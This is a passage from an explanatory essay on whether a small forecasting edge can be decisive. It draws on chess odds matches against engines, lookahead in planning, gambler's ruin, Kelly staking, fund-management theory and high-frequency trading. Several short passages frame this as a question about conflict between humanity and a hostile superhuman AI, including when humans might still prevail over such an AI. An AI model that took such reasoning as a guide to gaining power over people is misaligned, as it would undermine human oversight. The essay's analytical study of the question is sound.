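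Extra material is also worth less to weaker players. The post quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has played many odds games, as saying that a knight is worth around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is an international master, the rank below grandmaster. He put it at perhaps 600 points for a player rated 1800 and 50 for an average eight-year-old, since children lose pieces so often that one knight hardly matters.

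*When do brains beat brawn in chess* was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. It argued that an amateur can win with an extra queen. But several commenters pointed out that Stockfish chooses moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly. A human expert who is a queen down keeps the position complicated and sets traps that a perfect opponent would avoid but a weaker one might fall into.

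### Programs built to play at odds

Developers working with the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero have since built versions for odds games, prepared for positions with missing pieces and for opponents who make human mistakes. The improvement was large, but Stockfish had lacked both kinds of preparation, so it is hard to tell which one caused it. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each and 10 seconds added per move. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. In three earlier matches against grandmasters, the program Komodo Dragon had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10.

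Leela can give away more in faster games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to it 14–2 at knight odds. According to Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, with three minutes each and two seconds added per move. In early 2026 Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a series against Leela in which it played without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records more than 400 games by titled players at three minutes plus one second per move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, 20–14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the added second per move helped the humans a lot.

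Humans do much better with more time. The grandmaster Awonder Liang lost six of ten knight-odds games at three minutes plus two seconds and won none, but he lost none of the other four games in his match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) concluded that even strong players needed longer games to compete, and announced eight games at classical speed, in which players have hours to think. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a post showing that Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game, so he could no longer lose the match.

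Results from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose harder odds, while those who keep losing play on, and that many people play worse because they copy Leela's fast pace. A tournament for players from a Jerusalem chess club was a stricter test, with prize money and 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Starting without a rook, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody beat it with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97 per cent.

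Leela's advantage at odds came from better judgement of which positions would trouble a human. Stockfish already searched very deeply when it lost to the amateur, so these matches don't show that deeper search alone can make up for a missing rook. But search and judgement can support each other. The main developer of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, explained in a comment on the LessWrong post that some of its training games give one side up to eight times as much search as the other. The side with more search learns to steer towards positions in which its opponent is likely to go wrong, while the side with less learns to prefer simple positions, where a shallow search is only a small disadvantage.

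In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander (2026) puts computers' lead over the best human chess players at about 2.4 pawns and uses that figure to estimate how far forecasting could improve. The odds matches suggest that this is about right for slow games and too low for fast ones. Kaufman values a knight missing at the start of a game at about 3 pawns and a missing rook at about 4. He estimates that Leela would break even in classical chess with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds, so one pawn offsets roughly 200 rating points. If that rate holds for stronger players, the break-even handicap is 2.4 pawns against a player rated 2720 and 2 pawns against one rated 2800. In blitz, Nakamura lost at rook odds, a handicap of about 4 pawns.

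### Knowing what comes next and using it

A chess program has to compute its own lookahead. In other problems, a planner gets advance information from outside, as a driver does from an app that reports traffic ahead, and must then work out how to use it.

How much lookahead can add depends on how the rewards are distributed. In *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning*, Merlis, Baudry and Perchet (2024) compared planners who know only the probability of each reward with planners who also see in advance which rewards will appear. They found that lookahead can add most when rewards are very large but very unlikely. For example, suppose each of ten machines has a 1 per cent chance of paying out £100 today, and a visitor may try only one. If she chooses blindly, she wins £1 on average. If she can see in advance which machines will pay, her average rises to £9.56, because the chance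 that at least one will pay is 9.56 per cent. If she can see ten days ahead and choose which day to use her one try, it rises to about £63. But if every machine always paid £1, the same foresight would add nothing.

Even perfect information about the next few steps can be hard to use well. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner who moves between a limited number of states and collects rewards along the way. Chance determines which state follows each action, and the planner knows the probabilities. With ℓ-step lookahead, the planner also sees exactly which states would follow from every possible sequence of ℓ actions before choosing the first.

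A planner could list the best action for everything it might see, but the list grows quickly with lookahead. With ten states and two actions, one-step lookahead shows the current state and two possible next ones, which makes 10³, or 1,000, combinations. Two-step lookahead adds four more states and makes 10⁷ combinations, and three-step lookahead makes 10¹⁵. Pla and colleagues found a method for one-step lookahead that avoids this list and runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that the problem is *NP-hard* for two or more steps. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

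A planner may know exactly what the next two steps hold and still be unable to work out the best first step in any reasonable time. This is because each step gives the planner new information about what lies ahead. The best plan therefore never commits to the whole visible route, and has to allow for whatever the planner may learn later.

A planner given a second step of foresight can still ignore it and do as well as with one step, or use a rule of thumb that captures some of the benefit. The proof concerns the best possible use of the information in the hardest cases, and it assumes exact information and no opponent. Even so, the premise that the side with the lead can act on it in time must allow for the time needed to work out what to do. Two rivals with the same advance information may gain very different amounts from it if one can compute faster.

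### What chess leaves out

Looking further ahead is less useful when the starting position is uncertain. A general who plans ten moves ahead but is wrong about where the enemy is may do worse than one who plans two moves ahead and is right. When information is hidden, a good predictor also has more to discover, including choices the opponent has already made.

Chess also has no element of chance. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that in a very uncertain world, greater intelligence helps only on average over the long run and might not matter in a single struggle for power. Another argued that the complexity of real life favors greater intelligence, because there are far more good moves to find than in chess and humans probably miss most of them.

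In a chess odds game, a missing queen gives the other side 30 per cent more material, but in a real conflict one side can have ten times the resources of the other. Chess players also take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still makes only one move for each of its opponent's, whereas outside chess it might make many. The post's author thought that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but that humans could have an overwhelming advantage in resources if they caught a hostile AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers.

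People in real conflicts can also change the rules. They can recruit allies, hide until the odds improve or refuse to play, which a chess player in a losing position can't do. One commenter thought that a more ruthless version of Operation Bernhard, Germany's forgery of British banknotes in the Second World War, could have destroyed the British monetary system by secretly making selected people rich. Another replied that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances and then issued new notes that were harder to forge.

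## How repetition and leverage act on a small edge

A competitor with a small edge can gain more from it by staking more on each forecast or by acting on more forecasts. Suppose a bettor wins even-money bets 51 per cent of the time, an edge of 0.02, and will stake £10,000 in total. If she puts it all on one bet, she gains £200 on average but has a 49 per cent chance of losing £10,000. If she makes 10,000 separate bets of £1, she also gains £200 on average, but her chance of losing money overall is only about 2 per cent, and her chance of losing more than £100 is about one in 700.

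Leverage multiplies whatever the edge wins or loses and leaves the chance of winning where it was. Repetition is what raises that chance.

### Winning most of the rounds

Take a contest of n rounds, each an independent even-money bet, in which the overall winner is the side that wins more rounds. On average, the favoured side wins n(2p − 1) more rounds than it loses. Luck spreads the results around that average. The usual measure of spread, the standard deviation, is 2√(np(1 − p)), which is very close to √n when p is near one half. The average lead therefore grows in proportion to n, but the spread grows only in proportion to √n. Measured in standard deviations, the lead is about

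(2p − 1) × √n.

If one side has a 51 per cent chance of winning each round, its average lead after 100 rounds is two rounds, with a standard deviation of ten, so luck affects the result much more than the edge does. After 10,000 rounds, the average lead is 200 and the standard deviation is only 100. The favoured side wins a majority of 101 rounds about 58 per cent of the time, of 1,001 rounds about 74 per cent, and of 10,001 rounds about 98 per cent. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round reaches the same 98 per cent after about 400 rounds, because an edge five times as large needs one twenty-fifth as many rounds.

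A long run of wins can also reveal the edge to the rival, as it did for the attacker with a spy. In 10,000 fair rounds, a given side would end up 200 or more wins ahead only about one time in 40, so a rival who sees such a lead may suspect an edge and react before the favoured side is safely ahead.

### Playing until one side is ruined

Rivals may also play until one of them has nothing left, a contest that mathematicians call *gambler's ruin*. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives the favoured side's chances in a few steps. One side starts with i units out of a total of N and stakes one unit per round, winning with probability p and losing with probability q = 1 − p. Let P(i) be its chance of ending up with all N units. After one round it has either i + 1 or i − 1 units, so

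P(i) = pP(i + 1) + qP(i − 1).

Because p + q = 1, we can write the left-hand side as pP(i) + qP(i) and rearrange:

P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) × [P(i) − P(i − 1)].

Each further unit of starting capital adds q/p times as much to the chance of winning as the unit before it did. A side with no units has lost and a side with N units has won, so P(0) = 0 and P(N) = 1. Adding up the steps between them gives

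P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N).

In a fair game every unit adds the same amount, and P(i) is simply i/N.

At 51 per cent, q/p is 49/51, or about 0.961. When both sides start with m units, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + (q/p)^m). The favoured side wins 51 per cent of the time with 1 unit each, 60 per cent with 10 and 98 per cent with 100.

Only the number of stakes each side's capital can cover matters, so doubling the stake has the same effect as halving both sides' capital. If each side has £100, the favoured side's prospects depend on the stake as follows.

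| Stake per round | Chance that the favoured side wins everything | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | 98% | 4,820 |
| £2 | 88% | 1,900 |
| £10 | 60% | 99 |
| £100 | 51% | 1 |

The forecasts are equally good in every row. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, proves the general rule that doubling a constant stake lowers the chance of success when the odds are favourable and raises it when they are unfavourable. If the rules set no minimum stake, a player with favourable odds can bring her chance of success as close to certainty as she likes by staking less. At 50 pence a round, the chance in this example is 99.97 per cent.

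Gambler's ruin also provides the best mathematical support for the view that a slight lead can be decisive. Suppose the favoured side has 100 units and its rival has 9,900. If each round were fair, it would win the contest 1 per cent of the time. With a 51 per cent chance of winning each round, it wins the contest about 98 per cent of the time, almost as often as it would against a rival with 100 units. If the favoured side fails, it usually fails early. Once it has 300 units, its chance of losing them all is less than one in 100,000, however much the rival still has. Sigman shows that even against an opponent with unlimited funds, the favoured side survives forever with probability 1 − (q/p)^i, where p and q are its chances of winning and losing a round and i is the number of units it starts with. For a side that starts with 100 units, this is again about 98 per cent.

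However, the poorer side needs time: it gains about 9,700 units on average, at 0.02 units a round, so the contest lasts roughly 490,000 rounds, or more than 1,300 years at one round a day. It also needs enough units to survive the early rounds. Its chance of beating a much richer rival falls to about 33 per cent if it starts with 10 units instead of 100, and to 4 per cent if it starts with one.

### Why the weaker side should want few, large contests

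The same table can be read in reverse for a side that wins only 49 per cent of rounds, whose chances improve as the stakes grow. If each side starts with £100 and stakes £1 a round, the weaker side has a 2 per cent chance of winning everything. If it can stake the whole £100 on one round, it has a 49 per cent chance.

In the book from which Siegrist takes his title, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when the odds are unfavourable, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching a fixed target than *bold play*, which means staking everything on each round, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A player who wins 49 per cent of rounds and holds 25 of the 100 units in play can win them all under bold play with two wins in a row, which has a probability of 0.49², or 24 per cent. If she stakes one unit at a time, her chance is about 3 per cent. The difference is greater when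 the disadvantage is larger. A player who wins 40 per cent of rounds and starts with 10 units against an opponent's 10 has a 40 per cent chance if she stakes everything on one round, and less than a 2 per cent chance if she stakes one unit at a time.

Bold play works because it reduces the total amount staked. With a 49 per cent chance of winning each round, the weaker side loses an average of two pence for every pound it stakes. In the single round it stakes £100 and loses £2 on average. Over the 4,820 rounds of the slow game it stakes £4,820 and loses about £96 on average, nearly everything it had.

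The weaker side doesn't always have to risk everything at once, because many other strategies do as well as bold play. Suppose she holds 50 units and needs 80. Under bold play, she stakes 30. She could instead stake 10 and, if she wins, stake 20. If she loses either bet, she has 40 units left and stakes them all on one round. Her chance of success is 61 per cent either way. She can put off the all-in bet, and may never have to make it, but she cannot improve on 61 per cent by spreading her money over many small bets.

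Rivals in a conflict each decide how much to risk, so neither controls the size of the contest as a casino gambler controls the size of a bet. Pontiggia (2005), in *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities*, analyses contests in which two players each try to win the other's whole fortune. In the simplest version, both choose a stake without seeing the other's, each has a fixed chance of winning the round, and the winner takes what the other staked. A player who raises her stake can lose more but cannot win more, because her winnings depend on her rival's stake. Pontiggia notes that each player does best to stake one unit at a time if she expects the other to do so. The weaker side would prefer one large contest but cannot bring it about.

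In her two other versions, a larger stake also buys a better chance of winning the round. The weaker player then does best to stake everything every time, while the stronger one does best to stake a single unit. How much this helps the weaker player depends on the rule. Suppose each player has 100 units and the weaker one would win 49 per cent of rounds at equal stakes. Under one rule, a player's chance in each round is their share of the total staked, after weighting the weaker player's stake by 49 and the stronger player's by 51. Pontiggia's formula then gives the weaker player about a 49 per cent chance of winning everything, up from 2 per cent if both stake one unit. Under the other rule, the weaker player's chance in a round is their share of the total staked, multiplied by 0.98, so it can't exceed 98 per cent however much they stake. Because they must win a hundred rounds in a row,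 their overall chance is only about 7 per cent.

A weaker side therefore needs to make its own commitment affect the outcome, or to force the stronger side to risk a great deal at once, perhaps by attacking something the stronger side cannot do without. The side with better forecasts should keep the stakes small and refuse a single large contest, if it is content to win slowly.

### How much a favoured side should stake

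The smallest stakes are the safest for a favoured side, but they can take centuries to pay off. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out which stake makes capital grow fastest. He imagined a gambler who intercepts the results of baseball games over a private wire before other people learn them. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler can safely stake everything at even money each time and double his capital with every bet.

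If the wire sometimes transmits the wrong result, staking everything on each bet still gives the gambler the highest average capital. But a single error then costs him all he has, and if he keeps betting, an error is certain eventually.

Suppose he stakes a fixed fraction f of his capital instead. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, a starting capital of V₀ has become

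V = V₀(1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

Over a long run of bets, the share that he wins settles at p. The average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is therefore

G = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

G is largest where its slope is zero, which requires p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the *Kelly fraction* for even-money bets:

f = 2p − 1.

The best share of capital to stake is equal to the edge. Someone who wins 55 per cent of the time should stake 10 per cent of her capital on each bet. If she wins and loses in the expected proportions, her capital will double in about 138 bets. At 51 per cent, she should stake 2 per cent, and doubling takes about 3,470 bets. With the right stake, growth per bet is roughly half the square of the edge, so an edge one-fifth the size makes capital grow about 25 times more slowly. After 138 bets at 55 per cent, she still has a 28 per cent chance of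 having less than she started with.

Larger stakes eventually do harm because a win and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel out. If she gains 50 per cent and then loses 50 per cent, she has only 75 per cent of her original capital left. In general, one win and one loss multiply capital by 1 − f². When f is small, growth per bet is approximately

f(2p − 1) − f²/2.

The benefit from the edge rises in proportion to the stake, but the damage from ups and downs rises with the square of the stake. Growth peaks at the Kelly fraction and falls back to about zero at twice that fraction. The next table shows what happens to £1,000 over 100 bets, each with a 55 per cent chance of winning. The middle column assumes exactly 55 wins and 45 losses, in any order, and the last column is the average over all possible outcomes.

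| Share of capital staked each time | Capital after 55 wins and 45 losses | Average capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £1,455 | £1,647 |
| 10% | £1,650 | £2,705 |
| 20% | £986 | £7,245 |
| 50% | 14 pence | £131,501 |
| 100% | Nothing | £13.8 million |

A bettor who stakes 50 per cent each time is ruined for all practical purposes, even though she has a real edge and her average capital is 131 times what she began with. The average is that high because a few very lucky runs produce enormous fortunes. In the bottom row, the whole £13.8 million average comes from winning all 100 bets, which has a probability of about one in 10²⁶. The expected gain from a large stake, which makes leverage look attractive, is the same kind of average as those in the table's last column.

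Kelly's rule is for a gambler whose earlier results affect how much he can bet later. Suppose instead that his wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. A loss this week cannot reduce next week's stake, so Kelly said he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected gain. Kelly also accepted that if betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke.

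Within that limit, raising stakes can save a lot of time. The side that began with 100 units against 9,900 needed roughly 490,000 rounds at one unit a round. If it instead stakes 2 per cent of its capital, starting at 2 units a round and rising to nearly 200, it needs only about 23,000 rounds. This works only if the rival keeps accepting larger bets, which he may well refuse to do.

Borrowing can also be consistent with Kelly's rule, because the rule limits how much of one's capital to risk on a single bet. Suppose a share rises or falls by 1 per cent each day, equally often, and an investor predicts the direction correctly 51 per cent of the time. If she invests all her own money and borrows nothing, she risks 1 per cent of it each day. The Kelly fraction is 2 per cent, so, ignoring interest, she should borrow enough to hold a position of twice her capital. At four times her capital, her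 long-run growth falls to about zero, and with any larger position she will lose money over time even though she is right more often than wrong.

When the odds aren't even, the best stake may be small even if the edge is large. In the earlier example, where a rival puts a 12 per cent chance at 10 per cent, the edge was 0.20. Under Kelly's general formula, the best stake is only about 2.2 per cent of capital, because the bet still loses 88 per cent of the time. Capital then doubles in roughly 330 bets, much more slowly than with even-money bets at half the edge.

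### Overestimating one's own edge

To use Kelly's rule, a bettor must know how good her forecasts are. Suppose she is right 51 per cent of the time but believes the figure is 55 per cent. She then stakes 10 per cent of her capital on each bet instead of 2 per cent, and her capital typically halves about every 230 bets, even though she forecasts better than her rival.

A forecaster who overestimates her accuracy by one percentage point can lose the whole benefit of her edge. If she is right 51 per cent of the time and thinks it is 52, she stakes 4 per cent, twice the Kelly fraction, and her growth is zero. After 1,000 bets, she will usually have been right between 48 and 54 per cent of the time. She needs about 10,000 bets to tell 51 from 52 with reasonable confidence.

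Underestimating an edge does much less harm than overestimating it. A bettor who stakes half the Kelly fraction still gets about three-quarters of the maximum growth, while one who stakes double gets none. Someone unsure of her edge should therefore stake less than her best estimate suggests. Smaller edges are harder to measure and so call for more caution, and the resulting delay is longest when growth is already slow.

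A bettor who stakes everything on one forecast cannot find out that she has overestimated her edge until it is too late to change the stake. Small bets give her a record from which to correct her estimate and leave her with capital to bet using the corrected estimate.

### Many bets at the same time

Fund managers usually hold many positions at once, and they have their own version of the rule that reliability grows with the square root of the number of bets. Richard Grinold proposed it in 1989 as the *fundamental law of active management*. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, gives it as

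information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth.

The *information ratio* is a portfolio's return above its benchmark, such as a stock market index, divided by the volatility of that extra return. The *information coefficient* measures skill as the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the outcomes, from 0 for no skill to 1 for perfect foresight. *Breadth* is the number of independent bets in a year. *Quant 4.0* (2023) treats the law as an application of the central limit theorem, which also underlies the majority-of-rounds calculation.

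A manager who only predicts whether each share will beat the market, when either outcome is equally likely, has an information coefficient of 0.02 if she is right 51 per cent of the time. With 100 independent bets a year, her information ratio is 0.02 × √100, or 0.2. With 2,500 bets it is 1, and with 10,000 it is 2. A manager who is right 55 per cent of the time has a coefficient of 0.10 and reaches a ratio of 1 with 100 bets. A ratio of 0.2 means a 58 per cent chance of beating the benchmark in a given year, and a ratio of 2 means a 98 per cent chance, the same chances as for 101 and 10,001 rounds.

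Most of the difficulty lies in the word "independent". Menchero warns that many practitioners simply count the shares in a portfolio, which gives information ratios that are too optimistic. Shares tend to rise and fall together, and so do the errors of someone who uses one method to forecast all of them. If n equal bets have a correlation of ρ with one another, they reduce risk only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

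independent bets would. With 10,000 bets and a correlation of just 0.01, this comes to 99. The manager's information ratio falls from 2 to 0.2, and her chance of a winning year from 98 per cent to 58. Adding another million bets would barely help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100.

Skill can also vary from one period to the next, so that all the forecasts are good in some years and bad in others. Menchero cites a formula by Ding and Martin for this case, which caps the information ratio at average skill divided by the standard deviation of skill. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends the same quotient as a more consistent estimate of the ratio than Grinold's formula. If skill averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, Grinold's formula gives a ratio of 2 for 10,000 bets. Ding and Martin's gives about 0.9, and more bets cannot raise that above 1. Even at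 a ratio of 1, a manager will have a losing year about one time in six.

Extra bets can even lower the ratio if the forecaster is less skilled at them. *Quant 4.0* points out that a manager can find more bets by acting on weaker signals, but that these bring more false alarms and may lower the information coefficient. Suppose she has 100 bets with a coefficient of 0.10, for a ratio of 0.10 × √100, or 1. If she adds 300 equal bets on which she has no skill, her average coefficient drops to 0.025, and her ratio falls to 0.025 × √400, or 0.5.

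Michaud, Esch and Michaud, in *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, used simulations to argue that such attempts to add value are often unreliable and self-defeating because managers ignore the errors in their own estimates. New Frontier Advisors, where one of the three is chief investment officer, has objected to a roulette example that Grinold and his co-author Ronald Kahn used to explain the law. In their example, a casino has a small edge on every spin and makes its money over many spins. The firm accepts that the formula is very nearly right for a casino but considers investment decisions far more complex than a well-defined game of chance. A forecaster facing a rival who adapts can't rely, as a casino can, on knowing the edge exactly, on each trial being independent of the last, or on the odds staying the same.

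### One bet with everything on it

The claim that a slight lead can be decisive rested on premise 4, that the side with the lead can raise its stakes until a small edge yields a large gain. Leverage can make the average gain large, but it doesn't change the odds of winning. A side that stakes everything on one bet with a 51 per cent chance of success still loses 49 per cent of the time. Its better forecasts win it about one more such contest in a hundred than tossing a coin would.

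To have a 98 per cent chance of winning a single all-in contest, a side needs to be right 98 per cent of the time. With only a slight lead, it needs thousands of nearly independent rounds to reach the same chance, as well as a reserve that can survive the early losses and a rival who keeps playing. A trader who makes many small bets in a market has something like these conditions. Wars have far fewer rounds, and a general who commits his whole army on a 51 per cent forecast is in nearly the same position as one with no forecast.

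## What small prediction leads have earned in financial markets

Financial markets come closer than most contests to the conditions that make a small edge reliable. A trader can place thousands of bets a day, borrow to enlarge them, and quickly learn whether they made money. Exchanges also keep detailed records, so economists can sometimes measure the size of a lead and how much money it made.

### Races to an out-of-date price

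A stock exchange keeps a list of *quotes*, standing offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price. Suppose a dealer in London is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago. Anyone watching Chicago can predict that the shares will soon trade at about £10.02, so the dealer's offer is out of date. Several trading firms send orders to buy at £10.00, while the dealer sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The first firm to buy gets shares worth about £20 more than it paid, unless the dealer's cancellation arrives before any of the orders and prevents that loss. The messages that arrive later fail. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*, where latency means the delay before a message arrives.

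The traders in a race all make the same forecast, so the winner's only advantage is timing. Ordinary trading records don't show these races because they omit failed attempts. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) found the losers by using 2.2 billion messages, including failure notices, between the London Stock Exchange and its users from 43 trading days in 2015.

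The average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. In about 4 per cent of races, small random delays inside the exchange let the later message win. Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up less than a twentieth of a second of the trading day but accounted for 22 per cent of trading by value.

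Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and sent the first losing message in 87 per cent, so they had a clear lead over the rest of the market but not over one another. The most successful firm won 21 per cent of races in FTSE 100 shares and was the first loser in another 18 per cent. Together, the six did about 80 per cent of the trading at out-of-date prices but posted only 42 per cent of the quotes that the winners took, so on balance money moved from slower traders to faster ones.

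The average race was worth about £2, and a race at the 90th percentile brought in about £7. About one race in five showed a loss a second later. At £2 each, the 537 races a day in each large company's shares come to a little over £1,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth £60 million a year in the UK and about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The winners have to pay for their speed out of this money, and they have bought microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges. Everyone else pays about 42 pence for every £10,000 traded, which is hard to notice.

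These races fit the claim that being one step ahead is enough. A firm that arrives five microseconds ahead takes the whole prize, and would earn no more by arriving 500 microseconds ahead. But the winner can't increase its profit by betting more, because the out-of-date quote covers a fixed number of shares. Even with a billion pounds of credit, it could buy only 1,000 shares at £10.00 and would have to pay the new price for any others.

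### Being right slightly more than half the time

Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the American trading firm Renaissance Technologies, said that the firm was right 50.75 per cent of the time and that one could make billions that way. Aquilina and colleagues quote the remark from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*. They add that the head of Virtu, another trading firm, said 51 to 52 per cent of its trades made money. Both figures come from executives describing their own firms, and Mercer's is also hard to interpret because a hit rate doesn't show how large the gains were compared with the losses.

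If every bet were at even money, a hit rate of 50.75 per cent would give an average profit of 1.5 per cent of the stake. That edge is almost worthless on a single bet, but with about 18,000 independent bets a year it gives a 98 per cent chance of making money in any one year, and a roughly even chance of doing so 31 years in a row.

Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* reports that Medallion, Renaissance's best-known fund, had 31 winning years in a row from 1988 to 2018, with an average return of 66 per cent a year before fees. Zuckerman's book also made these figures public. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* puts the return higher, at almost 80 per cent a year before fees. Medallion's high fees meant that its investors received less than either figure. The sources all describe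 extraordinary returns, but outsiders have little to check them against.

Zuckerman thought that people overlooked the role of "ample and cheap leverage". The 7 Circles' blog post *Renaissance* quotes him as saying that a fund gets such leverage by having consistent returns. On this account, many small bets made the returns steady, and lenders then financed larger positions cheaply because the returns were steady. Zuckerman also listed a willingness to cap the fund's size among the firm's advantages. He gives no figure for the leverage or the cap in this comment, so we can't tell from it how much of the 66 per cent came from better forecasts and how much from borrowing.

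Compounding makes a cap necessary. At 66 per cent a year, $1 million would grow to about $6.7 trillion in 31 years. A fund can keep up such a rate only by paying out most of its profits, because the market doesn't have enough good bets to absorb them. Its owners can still become very rich, but their wealth grows by adding up each year's profits rather than by compounding, which makes them more like Kelly's gambler with an allowance of a dollar a week than the one who reinvests everything he wins.

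Renaissance also ran larger funds for outside investors. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that one of these gained 21.5 per cent in 2016 and another 10.7 per cent, while Medallion gained 25 per cent in a slow year for it. Simons, the firm's founder, agreed that the larger funds had done less well. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor who studied all three, called the returns of the two larger funds "relatively mundane", Institutional Investor reported. Renaissance was the firm best placed to repeat Medallion's results on a larger scale, and it did not, though this isn't a controlled test of size because the funds may have followed different strategies.

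Medallion also kept its edge for much longer than one might expect from the theory of repeated games, in which using a secret gradually reveals it. James Simons, a former codebreaker for the US government, refused to explain in any detail how the fund made its money. Fortune (2024) reports that competitors tried for decades to copy his methods without matching his returns. Markets make such secrecy easier because other traders can see prices and volumes but usually can't tell which orders came from the same firm.

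### Why larger bets have a smaller edge

Buying a share pushes its price up, so a trader with a large order pays more for the last shares than for the first. The *capacity* of an edge is the amount that a trader can stake before this effect, called *market impact*, removes the edge. Researchers have found that impact follows a fairly simple rule:

price change = c × σ × √(Q/V).

Here Q is the size of the order, V is the share's daily trading volume, σ is the usual size of its daily price move, and c is a constant. Because of the square root, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

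The best test of this rule is Sato and Kanazawa's (2024) *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Large investors usually split an order into many small ones, so the researchers treated a run of purchases or sales by the same trader as one order. They then estimated the power of Q that best fitted the price changes in each of 2,299 datasets on individual shares. The average was 0.489. When they simulated a market in which the true power was exactly one half, their method also gave 0.489, so they put the corrected figure at 0.500. The average for 1,293 very active traders was 0.493, which suggests that the rule applied to them too.

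We can use the rule to work out how much a forecast is worth. Suppose a trader correctly predicts that a share will rise by a fraction a of its price. If she buys Q pounds' worth and the square-root rule holds throughout her order, the average extra price she pays is two-thirds of the final price change. Her expected profit is therefore

Q × (a − ⅔cσ√(Q/V)).

Her profit is largest when cσ√(Q/V) = a, so she should keep buying until the price has risen to what she thinks the share is worth. The best amount to buy is V(a/cσ)², and the profit is a/3 times that amount. The table applies these formulas to a share with £100 million of daily trading and a usual daily movement of 2 per cent, with c at the Tokyo average of 0.842.

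| Rise the trader correctly predicts | Best amount to buy | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £353,000 | £118 |
| 0.2% | £1.41 million | £940 |
| 0.4% | £5.64 million | £7,520 |

When the predicted rise doubles, the most profitable purchase is four times as large and earns eight times the profit, so small leads earn much less than their size suggests. Borrowing doesn't help once the trader can afford the most profitable purchase. If she buys 2.25 times that amount, her profit falls to zero, and if she buys more, she loses money even though her forecast was correct. These figures overstate the profit because they leave out fees and the cost of selling the shares.

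In a market, a trader's edge shrinks as the stake grows, whereas premise 4 of the original argument, on raising the stakes, assumes that it stays the same. A trader can work around this by finding many separate forecasts, each with its own capacity. By the same calculation, eight independent forecasts of a 0.2 per cent rise, each about a different share, earn as much as one forecast of a 0.4 per cent rise.

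Market impact also reveals some of what the trader knows. When she buys, the price rises, and other people can infer that the share may be worth more, even if they have done no research. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that prices can't reveal everything informed traders know. If they did, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would have no information to reveal. Informed traders must therefore make enough profit to pay for their research. A better forecaster can expect to keep earning a profit, but it shrinks as more traders learn the same things.

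### A correct forecast that runs out of money

A trader who has borrowed can fail because her forecast takes too long to come true. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts to deliver German bonds on the same future date. One costs 240,000 marks in London and the other 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the first and sells the second is certain to gain 5,000 marks, because the two prices must meet by the delivery date. To open the position, she deposits 6,500 marks with the exchanges.

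Suppose the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 while the London price stays where it is. The Frankfurt exchange demands 5,000 marks from her at once. If she has the cash, she can pay and wait for her profit. Otherwise she must close the position and lose 5,000 marks, just when anyone opening the same position would be certain to gain 10,000. She was right about where the prices would end up, but she also needed to know how far apart they might move first.

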